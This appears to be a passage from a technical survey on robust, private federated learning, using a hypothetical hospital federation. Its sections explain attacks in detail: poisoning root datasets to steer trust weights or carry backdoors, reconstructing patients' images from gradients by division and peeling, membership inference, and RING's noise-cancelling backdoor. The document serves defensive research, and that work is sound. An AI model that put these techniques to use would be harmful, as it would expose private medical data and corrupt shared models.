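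The same split applies to a reference update. Let $\nabla F$ be the gradient on the honest clients' data, $\nabla F_R$ the gradient on the distribution that supplies the root examples, and $\hat g$ the average gradient over $n$ independent root examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \nabla F \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \nabla F_R - \nabla F \rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2/n}_{\text{sampling noise}} .$$

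Once the two terms are equal, even an unlimited supply of further examples can only halve the squared error.

FLTrust's theorem has only the noise term, because it assumes that the root data and the clients' data come from one distribution. *Bant* (2025) criticises this assumption as out of place in federated learning. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, replace it with a limit on the mismatch. In their method the clients send compressed gradients, and the server weights each one by its agreement with the server's own gradient, minus a penalty for size. Write $f$ for the average loss of the honest clients and $f_0$ for the loss on the server's data. The assumption is that

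$$\lVert \nabla f_0(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1 \lVert \nabla f(w)\rVert^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1 .$$

Without compression, their guarantee after $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$ has the form

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\gamma T} + \frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1} + C_2\gamma ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ collect the remaining constants. More rounds shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the last, but neither affects the middle one. With $\eta_1 = 0.5$ it equals $4\eta_0$, and it grows without limit as $\eta_1$ approaches 1. A larger server dataset lowers $\eta_0$ only until the sampling noise is gone. This is an upper bound, so training may do better than the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will.

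### How a mismatched reference shifts the weights

Return to the four updates $(3,4)$, $(1,0)$, $(-10,0)$ and $(8,-6)$. In the earlier calculation, the server's films gave no information about $w_2$. Now suppose the server uses a public archive on which the loss is

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac12 (w_1-3)^2 + \tfrac12 (w_2+4)^2 .$$

A negative $w_2$ fits the archive's data better, perhaps because its labels follow a different convention. One training step with a learning rate of 0.2 turns the reference from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,-0.8)$.

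| Update | Sender | Cosine with $(0.6,-0.8)$ | Trust score | Share of the weight | Share with the old reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ | honest | −0.28 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| $(1,0)$ | honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 38% | 42% |
| $(-10,0)$ | malicious | −0.6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| $(8,-6)$ | malicious | 0.96 | 0.96 | 62% | 33% |

FLTrust now gives no weight to the honest hospital that sent $(3,4)$ and 62% of the weight to the remaining attacker, although neither has changed its update. The combined update is about $(0.88,-0.37)$, compared with $(0.83, 0)$ under the old reference. Without any attackers, it would be $(1,0)$, compared with $(0.85, 0.30)$ before. The mismatch therefore stops progress on $w_2$ when every client is honest and reverses it when there is an attack.

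An attacker who knows the archive can do more damage. With an accurate reference, the sideways push before the final division peaked at 0.5. If the reference is tilted by an angle $\varphi$ toward the attacker's target direction, the peak becomes $\tfrac12(1+\sin\varphi)$. Here $\sin\varphi$ is 0.8, so the attacker can reach 0.9.

Other tests fail on the same archive. With its penalty constant set to 0.1, Zeno's score is −22 for $(3,4)$, 2.4 for $(1,0)$, −90 for $(-10,0)$ and −12 for $(8,-6)$. A server that keeps the two highest-scoring updates, $(1,0)$ and $(8,-6)$, keeps one honest update and one malicious one.

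In this example, BR-DRAG changes the hospital's honest update from $(3,4)$ to $(0.60,-0.22)$, which moves $w_2$ in the wrong direction. Even without attackers, the average of the two honest updates becomes $(0.76,-0.19)$. FLTrust would at least have left $w_2$ unchanged, although BR-DRAG should be better suited to unusual clients because Xiao and colleagues designed it to avoid discarding them.

When Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from BR-DRAG's root dataset, it still beat their version of FLTrust with a complete root dataset. It is unclear how severe this test was, because the experiment used CIFAR-100 according to the paper's text but CIFAR-10 according to the figure's caption. Three classes are 3% of CIFAR-100's classes and 30% of CIFAR-10's.

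Mismatch can also stop training early. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the reference $g_0$, and a weighted average of vectors of equal length can't be longer than each of them. The global model therefore moves by at most $\alpha\lVert g_0\rVert$ per round. A reference computed on the whole archive is zero at $(3,-4)$, the best model for the archive, so the hospitals' updates can't move the model any further once it gets there.

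The server cannot easily diagnose these problems from the scores. A hospital that scores zero round after round may be malicious, or it may treat patients whom the archive leaves out.

### Missing classes, labels, sensors and time

Reweighting can't make up for a class that is missing from the public data. If tuberculosis is rare in the public archive and the operator knows how common it is in the hospitals, the server can give each tuberculosis film more weight. But if the archive has no tuberculosis films, an operator with no other labelled films can't measure how well the model detects the disease.

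Labels can differ even when the films look alike. Suppose 6% of films show healed scars from old tuberculosis, which the archive labels "tuberculosis" and the hospitals label "clear". A model that matches the hospitals' labels perfectly can score at most 94% on the archive. Each honest update that moves the model towards the hospitals' convention raises the archive loss, so the server penalises hospitals for updates that are correct for their own task. Reweighting cannot help, because the same film would have a different label in each source.

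Differences between sensors and populations change the inputs. An archive from newer X-ray machines may have sharper images, and one from another country may have younger patients. Data that the operator collects itself can also differ from the clients' data. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction. The operator can trust the people who typed those examples, but employees of a technology company may not write like the keyboard's other users.

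One response is to use a separate reference dataset for each group of similar clients. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) groups clients under intermediate servers called fog nodes, which compute the trust scores locally. The paper also tests the method on safari images, as a model of wildlife monitoring at separate sites. Grouping helps if each group's reference data resembles its members' data. The chest clinic would be in a group by itself and would need a trusted set of tuberculosis films.

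A public dataset that matches the clients' data today may not match it next year. Hospitals may replace their machines or a new infection may spread, but an archive published before the change stays the same. This raises $\eta_0$ while the number of root examples remains fixed. Keeping the match requires newly labelled examples. Choi and colleagues test how a method that draws fresh validation data from clients performs under such drift.

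### FLTrust with a biased root dataset

Cao and colleagues directly measured one form of mismatch by building root datasets of 100 examples, with a chosen share from a single class and the rest drawn evenly from the other classes. On a ten-class dataset, a share of 10% means no bias. As in their main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Share of root examples from one class | MNIST-0.5 error, no attack | MNIST-0.5 error, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10 error, no attack | CIFAR-10 error, adaptive attack |
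|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Only the root dataset changes in this experiment, so it comes close to isolating the accuracy loss from mismatched data. At 80% bias on MNIST-0.5, accuracy falls by 6 percentage points without an attack and by 84 points under the adaptive attack. At 60% bias on CIFAR-10, it falls by 3 points without an attack and by 48 points under the adaptive attack. An operator who tested the defence on honest clients would see a small drop in accuracy and could miss how much protection the defence had lost.

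A badly biased root dataset can be worse than no defence. On MNIST-0.5, plain averaging had an error of 28% under the worst untargeted attack in the main experiments, while FLTrust with 80% bias had an error of 90%. On CIFAR-10, the same bias ruined the model even when every client was honest, while plain averaging without an attack had an error of 16%.

Bias had little effect on the backdoor attack, whose success rate stayed at or below 4% on both datasets. This is probably because rescaling shrinks the attack's very large updates regardless of the reference's direction. For CIFAR-10 at 80% bias, the low rate is little evidence that the defense worked, because the model itself no longer did.

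The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of mismatch from that of noise. If 80 of 100 root examples show one digit, the other nine digits have about two each. Some of the accuracy loss may come from having so few examples of those digits, and a root dataset of 1,000 with the same proportions might do better. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset only in the unbiased case.

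The more important limit is that every root example came from the clients' own data pool, so the images had the same origin and labelling rules as the clients' images. Every class was also present until the bias reached 100%. The results therefore show the effect of class imbalance, but not the effect of using a public dataset from another source, which can be imbalanced and also differ in its images and labels.

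*XFED* (2026) repeated the test on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. Without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.9% at 10% bias to 68.5% at 50% and 60.2% at 90%. This decline was steady, whereas accuracy on the image datasets changed little at first and then collapsed. A level of bias that is safe for one task may therefore not be safe for another.

### Training the server on out-of-distribution data

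Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, gave the server data from a different source than the clients' data. When clients held EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 synthetic characters made from a cursive font at five angles and four sizes. Many EMNIST classes mix upper and lower case, but the synthetic set had one case per class. When clients held CIFAR-10, the server had 900 photographs from STL-10, with 100 for each of nine classes and none for frogs. A model trained on either server set alone reached about 22% accuracy.

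The server could use this data in two ways. First, it could filter updates. The angle filter rejected any update whose cosine similarity to the server's own descent direction was negative, and the loss filter discarded the half of the updates with the lowest Zeno-style scores. The server then took the geometric median of the remaining updates and capped its size. Second, it could train the resulting model for a few steps on the same data, which is called server learning. A weight $\gamma$ controlled how strongly this training changed the model.

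Half the malicious clients reversed their updates, and the other half trained on wrong labels. The table shows accuracy (%) for the more uneven of the two data splits across clients, with $\gamma = 0.1$ wherever the server trained.

| Filter | Server learning | EMNIST, 0% malicious | 30% | 60% | CIFAR-10, 0% malicious | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.8 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
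| Angle | no | 83.5 | 69.1 | 14.3 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 11.1 |
| Loss | no | 84.1 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 67.4 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| None | yes | 84.9 | 81.7 | 7.8 | 71.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| Angle | yes | 84.1 | 82.6 | 37.7 | 68.7 | 61.8 | 16.1 |
| Loss | yes | 83.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

Without server learning, both filters made the model worse when 30% of clients were malicious. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median can already cope with a malicious minority, so a filter that also removes honest updates does more harm than good. The server sampled 20 clients per round, about 6 of them malicious, so at least 4 of the 10 updates that the loss filter removed were honest.

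When 60% of clients are malicious, the sample has about 12 attackers and 8 honest clients. A perfect loss filter would leave 2 attackers and all 8 honest clients, restoring the honest majority that the geometric median requires. The filter got close enough to this only when the server also trained on its own data. On CIFAR-10, combining the filter with server training reached 44.6% accuracy, about double what training on the server's photographs alone could achieve, so the honest clients were still contributing.

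Mai and colleagues argue that foreign server data can help as long as its distance from the clients' overall distribution is small compared with the distances between individual clients. This would explain why such poor data helped in a very uneven federation. An operator therefore has to know both distances, but the server cannot observe either directly.

Raising $\gamma$ to 2 also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 71.4% to 67.7% without attackers or a filter. On EMNIST with the less uneven division and $\gamma = 0.5$, the angle filter reached only 68.4% without attackers, against 85.5% with no filter. When 30% of clients were malicious, it reached 35.1%. Mai and colleagues found that the server's training had pulled the model into a low region of the server's loss, where the filter rejected the clients' updates and learning stopped. FLTrust can stall for a similar reason when it reaches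 the best model for its root data. The loss filter avoids this stall because it always accepts half the updates.

These results show that mismatched data can be useful, but not how much the mismatch lowers accuracy. Measuring that would require a comparison with 900 server examples from the clients' own distribution, which the published results don't include. The attackers also didn't adapt to the server's data, and the researchers report only overall accuracy. Frogs make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a model could do well overall and still fail on frogs, the one class missing from the server's data.

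### Weighting sources by their discrepancy

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, developed a theory for combining data of unknown quality. A learner has a small reference dataset from the target distribution $D_T$ and larger datasets from $N$ untrusted sources with distributions $D_i$. Let $\epsilon_i(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the expected loss of a model $h$ on source $i$ and on the target. The discrepancy between them is the largest difference in loss for any model in the class $\mathcal H$ that the learner might choose:

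$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_i, D_T) = \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\lvert \epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)\rvert .$$

In the healed-scar example, a model that labels every film as the hospitals do has an error rate of 0% on their films and 6% on the archive. If the class contains that model, the discrepancy is at least 0.06.

Suppose the learner gives source $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and trains a model $\hat h_\alpha$ on the weighted data. With $m_i$ examples from source $i$ and losses of at most $M$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

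$$\epsilon_T(\hat h_\alpha) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sum_i \alpha_i \mathcal R_i + 2\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(D_i,D_T) + 6M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}} .$$

Here $h_T^*$ is the best model for the target, and $\mathcal R_i$ measures how easily the model class fits random noise. The third term is mismatch and has no sample size in it. The last term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the sources grow. Konstantinov and Lampert treat $\mathcal R_i$ as roughly equal for all sources and choose the weights that minimise

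$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(S_i,S_T) + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}} ,$$

where $S_i$ and $S_T$ are the actual samples. A very large $\lambda$ weights every source by its size, as in federated averaging. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source nearest the reference.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two sources have 100 examples each. One matches the reference exactly and the other has a discrepancy of 0.05. The second source gets 31% of the weight, because its examples reduce the error from noise by more than its mismatch adds. It would get no weight if its discrepancy were 0.1 or more. With 10,000 examples in each source, that cutoff falls to 0.01, so the second source is excluded. A slightly mismatched source is therefore worth including only when data are scarce.

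Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on classifying reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. For each product, they learned a classifier using 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of each other product as the sources. The method's average error was 28.9%, against 30.1% for training on the reference set alone and 31.2% for training on all the data. They also divided animal photographs into a reference set and 59 sources, and corrupted some sources with wrong labels, blurring, dead pixels or swapped colours. With 50 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did no better or worse than training on the reference set alone.

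In every test the reference came from the target distribution, as the theory requires. If the operator uses an archive with distribution $D_R$ instead, the method measures the distance to the wrong target. Discrepancy obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(D_i,D_T) \le \sum_i \alpha_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(D_i,D_R) + d_{\mathcal H}(D_R,D_T) .$$

The learner can reduce the first sum by choosing better weights, but not the last term, which doesn't depend on the weights.

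Even a matched reference doesn't protect unusual honest clients. Konstantinov and Lampert aimed to suppress irrelevant data as well as corrupted data, and the discrepancy doesn't separate the two. If the target is the average patient across ten hospitals, the chest clinic's films are far from it and get little weight. That is reasonable for a learner with one narrow task, such as classifying reviews of a single book, but a federation that wants a model for all its members would lose the information about tuberculosis in the clinic's films.

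### Poisoned public data

An attacker can also create the mismatch. Cao and colleagues say this could happen to a root dataset if the operator collects it from the internet or an insider tampers with it. A checksum can show that a download matches the published file, but not that the published labels were correct.

It may not take many examples. Suppose each of 100 root films would move the model by $(1,0)$, and an attacker replaces ten of them with films that would each move it by $(-3,-8)$. The average becomes

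$$0.9\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(-3,-8) = (0.6,-0.8),$$

which is the reference that gave the attacker 62% of the weight. The ten films push about 8.5 times as hard as the others, and wrong labels can have that effect. If a two-class model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, reversing the label makes the film's gradient nine times larger and turns it around.

A poisoned archive could also help a backdoor get past the defense. If the archive contains films labeled "clear" that have a white square in the corner, an update that carries the backdoor lowers the loss on those films. The server's own reference update would also contain the backdoor, and updates from honest hospitals would score worse because they lack it.

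Xiao and colleagues tested a cruder form of contamination by corrupting part of the root dataset with noise. With 5% of the root dataset corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as their version of FLTrust was with clean data. They recommend removing duplicates and outliers and checking labels by hand. These measures should catch random noise more easily than a few dozen plausible films with consistently wrong labels, a case their experiment doesn't cover.

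Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, a root dataset whose parts have different levels of trust, with more weight given to the more trusted parts. One way to set those levels is to use Konstantinov and Lampert's method, treating the public archive as another untrusted source and measuring its discrepancy from a small set of verified films. The verified films must come from the target distribution, which in the hospital federation means the hospitals' own patients.

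## What clients reveal when their data is used for checking

A public archive may not represent the hospitals' patients, so a federation may prefer to check updates on the hospitals' own films. This can expose information about those patients to the server or other hospitals. Some of these leaks are certain, some have been shown in experiments, and others are only hypothetical.

| What a hospital shares | Who receives it | What the recipient could learn | Evidence |
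|---|---|---|---|
| Validation films | Server | The films and their labels | Certain, because the hospital sends them |
| Its own model, for testing | Validators | Films used in training, or whether a given film was used | Experiments, mostly under favourable conditions |
| Its own update, unmasked | Server | The same | Experiments, with higher success if the server tampers with the model |
| Blank entries in a report | Server | Diagnoses that are rare or absent at the hospital | Follows from the reporting rule |
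| Scores | Server | The mix of diagnoses, or whether one film is in the validation set | Mostly hypothetical |

If each of the ten hospitals hands over 50 films, the operator holds 500 private images without attacking anything, and a hospital can't undo the disclosure if someone later breaks into the server. Kabir and colleagues consider such access contrary to the purpose of federated learning. The films can stay at the hospitals if the models are sent there instead, but a model also contains information about the films used to train it.

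### How gradient inversion works

A validator in the hospital federation already has the global model that every hospital started the round with. When it receives another hospital's model to test, it can subtract the global model to get that hospital's update. Reconstructing training examples from such an update is called gradient inversion.

In the simplest case, the reconstruction takes one division. Suppose each neuron in the model's first layer computes $z = w\cdot x + b$ from all the pixels $x$ of a film, and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. If one film activates the neuron, the gradient is $c\,x$ for the weights and $c$ for the bias, so

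$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b} .$$

For a film with three pixels of brightness $(0.2, 0.9, 0.5)$ and $c = -0.4$, the weight gradient is $(-0.08, -0.36, -0.20)$ and the bias gradient is $-0.4$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the three pixels exactly. A validator sees the change in the model instead of the gradient, but after a single training step the two differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in the division.

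With a batch of films, each neuron's gradient is a sum over all the films that activate it. Suppose a second neuron responds to the same film and to another one, $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$, and its total gradients are $(0.26, -0.13, 0.05)$ and $0.3$. Dividing gives $(0.87, -0.43, 0.17)$, which can't be a film because one brightness is negative. However, an attacker who has recovered the first film can run it through a copy of the model and find that it contributed $(-0.04, -0.18, -0.10)$ and $-0.2$. Subtracting this contribution leaves $(0.30, 0.05, 0.15)$ and $0.5$, and dividing these gives the second film.

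In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) repeat this subtraction until no neuron responds to exactly one remaining image. The attacker needs each image's label to calculate its contribution, so it tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate is a mixture of images and the attacker discards it.

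The table shows the share of each batch that was recovered without tampering with the model. ImageNet contains photographs, and HARUS contains readings from smartphone motion sensors.

| Batch size | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | HARUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% | 100% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% | 47.5% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

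A server can recover much more of the data if it sets the model's parameters to suit the attack. After calibrating the parameters on one batch of similar data, such a server recovered 98.7% of a batch of 350 CIFAR-10 images. Validators can't normally do this, because they don't choose the model that other clients train.

When an attack recovers only a small part of a batch, the exposed images may not be a random sample. In one batch of 256, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 61 images, mostly unusual ones that activated neurons few others activated. If the same is true of X-rays, patients with rare conditions may face the greatest risk.

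These results come from a two-layer network with random initial weights and clients that take one training step. A hospital that makes several passes over 20,000 films sends an update that reveals them much less directly. *No More Guessing* (2026) shows that local training doesn't fully protect a client's data. Its attack perfectly rebuilt at least a quarter of a client's 1,024 income records after several local steps, and more than half in most settings. But the attacker set the model's starting parameters, and local training changed the model very little because the learning rate was only 0.0001.

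### Inversion by matching gradients

Most modern image classifiers don't begin with a fully connected layer, so the division doesn't apply to them directly. An attacker can instead search for an image that would have produced the observed gradient. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, describe the procedure. The attacker infers the label from the gradient, starts with a dummy image such as random noise, and computes the gradient that this image would produce. It then changes the image to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats. With $(x^*, y^*)$ as the private image and label and $\hat y$ as the inferred label, the search minimises

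$$D\big(\nabla L(x,\hat y),\, \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $R$ is an optional penalty for images that don't look natural.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the error that remains after a long search. The bound grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch, so moving from a single 32 × 32 image to sixteen 224 × 224 images multiplies it by 28. The proof assumes a strongly convex search problem, which a neural network doesn't guarantee, but larger batches and higher resolution also weakened the attack in the paper's experiments. Many local steps weaken it too, and later training rounds leak less because a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images.

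Researchers disagree about whether batches dominated by one class, such as the chest clinic's, are easier or harder to reconstruct. Guo and colleagues find that repeated labels make reconstruction harder, because the gradients resemble one another. Wei and colleagues report that batches with only one or two classes are easier to reconstruct, at least for faces and digits, where images within a dataset look alike. A clinic's narrow range of diagnoses is therefore not reliable protection.

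The strongest evidence that gradient inversion is hard comes from Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They gave the attacker the correct label and a batch of one image, which should make reconstruction as easy as possible. Of five modern architectures trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable image. In a ResNet-18, a change as small as placing normalisation after each convolution instead of before it defeated the attack.

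Valadi and colleagues' attacker had no model of what the client's images look like, and they say their conclusions don't cover attackers who have one. A curious server may lack such a model, but a hospital acting as validator could build one from its thousands of chest X-rays. The study's results are also limited to images. Many hospital models use tables of patient data, and these models are more likely to begin with the fully connected layer that allows exact recovery.

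Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the national privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct another's private information from the model weights. The regulatory position has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that a project assesses its specific risks.

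FLShield sends validators blends of several clients' models to reduce what the validators learn. Kabir and colleagues got no recognisable images when they attacked the blends.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker must already have the record, so the attack doesn't reveal what the film looks like. It may still reveal something sensitive, because a person whose film helped train the chest clinic's model was probably a patient there.

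In the passive form, the attacker looks for signs that the model fits the record unusually well, such as a correct answer given with high confidence. A validator can compare the global model with the clinic's model. Suppose the global model gives the correct diagnosis for a patient's film a probability of 0.60 and the clinic's model gives it 0.95, so the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05. If the loss usually falls only to 0.36 on similar films that the clinic has never seen, the larger drop suggests that the clinic trained on this one. It does not prove it, because some films are easy to classify.

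Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, developed an active membership inference attack. A malicious client trains on the target record with a wrong label, which pushes the global model towards misclassifying it. If an honest client has the same record with the correct label, its updates push the model back. The attacker therefore infers membership if the global model keeps classifying the record correctly. To avoid detection, the attacker mixes in gradients from correctly labelled records until its update differs in angle from the honest updates no more than they differ from one another. Mo and colleagues report that the attack was highly accurate and got past all the robust combination rules they examined. Their own defence reduced the attack's accuracy but did not eliminate the threat.

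That attack uses only the global model, so it can succeed even without validation. Validation exposes clients further if it sends their own models out for testing. With ten hospitals of equal size, the global model averages the clinic's update with nine others, while a validator that tests the clinic's own model receives that update on its own. This should make membership easier to detect, but Mo and colleagues did not test an attacker with that access.

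### What reports reveal about the validator

Validators also disclose information when they report results. In FLShield, a validator reports how much each candidate model changes the loss on each class. Kabir and colleagues suggest that validators with fewer than a minimum number of examples of a class leave that class's entry blank. The server fills the gap with an estimate before comparing reports.

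Suppose the minimum is ten, and a hospital reports 0.12 for pneumonia, nothing for tuberculosis and 0.05 for clear. If the hospital is following the rule, the blank reveals that it has fewer than ten tuberculosis films in its validation set. This may not be sensitive for a large hospital. But if each client is one person's phone or medical device, a blank indicates a diagnosis that the person probably doesn't have, and a blank that later becomes a number can reveal a new diagnosis. Whoever runs the server can see this in the reports without mounting an attack. Estimating the missing value afterwards doesn't help, because the server has already received the blank.

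The numbers that validators report may reveal less. Kabir and colleagues compared reports from 100 validators, each with half its clothing images from one class. When validators reported by class, reports from those with the same dominant class were 0.0126 apart on average, compared with 0.0128 for those with different dominant classes. When each validator instead reported a single loss per model for its whole dataset, some reports clustered by dominant class. Reporting by class hid the class mix better, as long as every validator had enough examples to fill in every entry. The researchers tested whether honest reports agree, but not whether an attacker could extract private data from them. They also assume an honest server, though they offer a version that uses secure two-party computation for a curious server.

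A dishonest server could learn more by choosing which models validators test. It could send a model that answers "tuberculosis" for every film. If a validator then reports an accuracy of 0.24 on 50 films, 12 of them are tuberculosis films. The server could also send two models that give the same answers except on one patient's film. If the reported accuracy changes from 0.88 to 0.90, that film is in the validation set. This second attack is hypothetical, because building two networks that differ on a single film may be difficult, but it shows how even an average can disclose an individual record.

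### The noise that differential privacy requires

Differential privacy prevents such inferences by adding random noise to what a client releases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $A$,

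$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in A] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in A] + \delta .$$

The privacy budget is $\epsilon$, and a smaller $\epsilon$ gives more protection. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one film can make any report at most 2.72 times as likely. An observer who thought a film had a 50% chance of being in the dataset could be at most 73% sure it was there after seeing the report.

Suppose a hospital reports accuracy on the same 50 films in each of 500 rounds, with a total budget of 1. Replacing one film changes accuracy by at most $1/50 = 0.02$. The simplest method divides the budget equally, which leaves $1/500 = 0.002$ per round, and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The required scale is the largest possible change divided by the budget:

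$$\frac{0.02}{0.002} = 10 .$$

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, but a noisy report of it might be −8 or 13. The server would learn almost nothing about the model from such a report.

Gaussian noise allows a more economical calculation if the hospital accepts a small $\delta$. One film can change each of the 500 reports by 0.02, so it can move the whole list of reports by a distance of at most $0.02\sqrt{500} \approx 0.45$. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of

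$$\sigma = \frac{0.02\sqrt{500}\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/0.00001)}}{1} \approx 2.2 .$$

The formula is slightly conservative, and an exact calculation gives about 1.7, but either figure exceeds the whole range of accuracy.

The calculation also understates the noise needed. A validator that tests ten updates in each round releases ten times as many reports, which raises the Gaussian noise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 6.9. Reports for rare classes need more noise too. If a hospital has only five tuberculosis films, replacing one can change its tuberculosis accuracy by 0.2 instead of 0.02.

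Institutions with a larger validation set avoid much of the problem. With 5,000 films instead of 50, each film affects the result a hundredth as much, and the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 0.022, or about two percentage points. Many phones will never have that much labelled data, but a federation of phones can average reports from many validators, which divides the noise by $\sqrt m$ for $m$ independent reports. The federation can also ask each validator less often, so that each report can use more of the budget. In the table, the budget stays at 1 and each validator uses 50 examples.

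| Arrangement over 500 rounds | Noise in one report (standard deviation) | Noise in each round's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals report every round, Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 phones report every round, Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 phones report once each, 20 per round, Gaussian noise | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 phones report once each, 20 per round, Laplace noise | 0.028 | 0.006 |

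With Gaussian noise, asking each phone only once makes its report much less noisy but leaves fewer reports to average. These effects cancel, so the average from 20 phones is no noisier than the average from 10,000. Laplace noise is better when each phone answers only a few times, and it reduces the noise error in the average to less than one percentage point. With only 20 phones and 1,000 examples per round, sampling error is then larger than the privacy noise.

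Ten hospitals with small validation sets don't have enough reports to average out the noise. They could add less noise if secure aggregation showed the server only the average score and hid the individual ones. The noise in that average could then fall from $2.2/\sqrt m$ to $2.2/m$, or 0.22 for ten hospitals, which is still too much to detect a change of a few points. The hospitals could also run the check in only a few rounds, but this would leave the other rounds unprotected.

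The guarantee covers one film at a time, so a patient with several films gets less protection. It also fails completely if validators keep leaving blanks. A hospital with ten tuberculosis films reports a number and one with nine leaves a blank, so replacing a single film can produce an output that was impossible before. To prevent this, validators would have to send something for every class, and the decision about what to send would also have to be private.

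### Protecting updates hides attackers

Clients can also apply differential privacy to their updates before anyone tests them. During training, a client limits the size of each example's gradient, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. This limits what gradient inversion or membership inference can reveal about any one record.

The noise makes malicious updates harder to identify. Li and colleagues first tested attackers who added the noise as required. The attackers' backdoors became weaker, but several existing defences could no longer distinguish their updates from those of honest clients. Li and colleagues then designed an attack called RING, in which malicious clients coordinate their noise so that it cancels. In a simplified version, one attacker sends the backdoor plus a random vector $r$ and another sends the backdoor minus $r$. Each update looks noisy on its own, but their average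 contains the backdoor without the noise. Across four image and text datasets, RING achieved an average attack success rate of 90.3% against six defences, including FLShield. Li and colleagues found no countermeasure that avoided a substantial loss of accuracy or privacy.

Secure aggregation creates a more direct conflict, because it hides the separate updates that loss tests, FLTrust and FLShield's blending all need. Switching it off can expose much of a client's data. If ten hospitals each take one training step on 64 images, the sum of their gradients is proportional to the gradient on all 640. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's ImageNet results, an attacker who sees the gradient for a batch the size of one hospital's recovers 99.7% of it, but at a batch size of 600 the figure is 1.9%. They also cite evidence that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, so it reduces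 the leak without removing it.

A server can't avoid the conflict by testing several sums. A leave-one-out test would give it the sums with and without one client, and the difference is that client's update. In the earlier example with values of 5, 7 and 11, the total is 23 and the sum without the third hospital is 12, so the third hospital must hold 11. Sums over overlapping groups can also reveal individual values. From the pairwise sums 12, 16 and 18, the server can calculate that the first hospital holds $(12+16-18)/2 = 5$.

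Groups that don't overlap are safer, but then the server can accept or reject only whole groups. With two groups of five hospitals each, one malicious update can cause the server to discard four honest ones, possibly including the chest clinic's. Larger groups hide each hospital better, but each rejection can discard more honest updates. To test individual updates without showing them to the server, a federation needs other protection, such as a secure enclave or the encrypted computation in SLVR, which can also hide the validators' scores.

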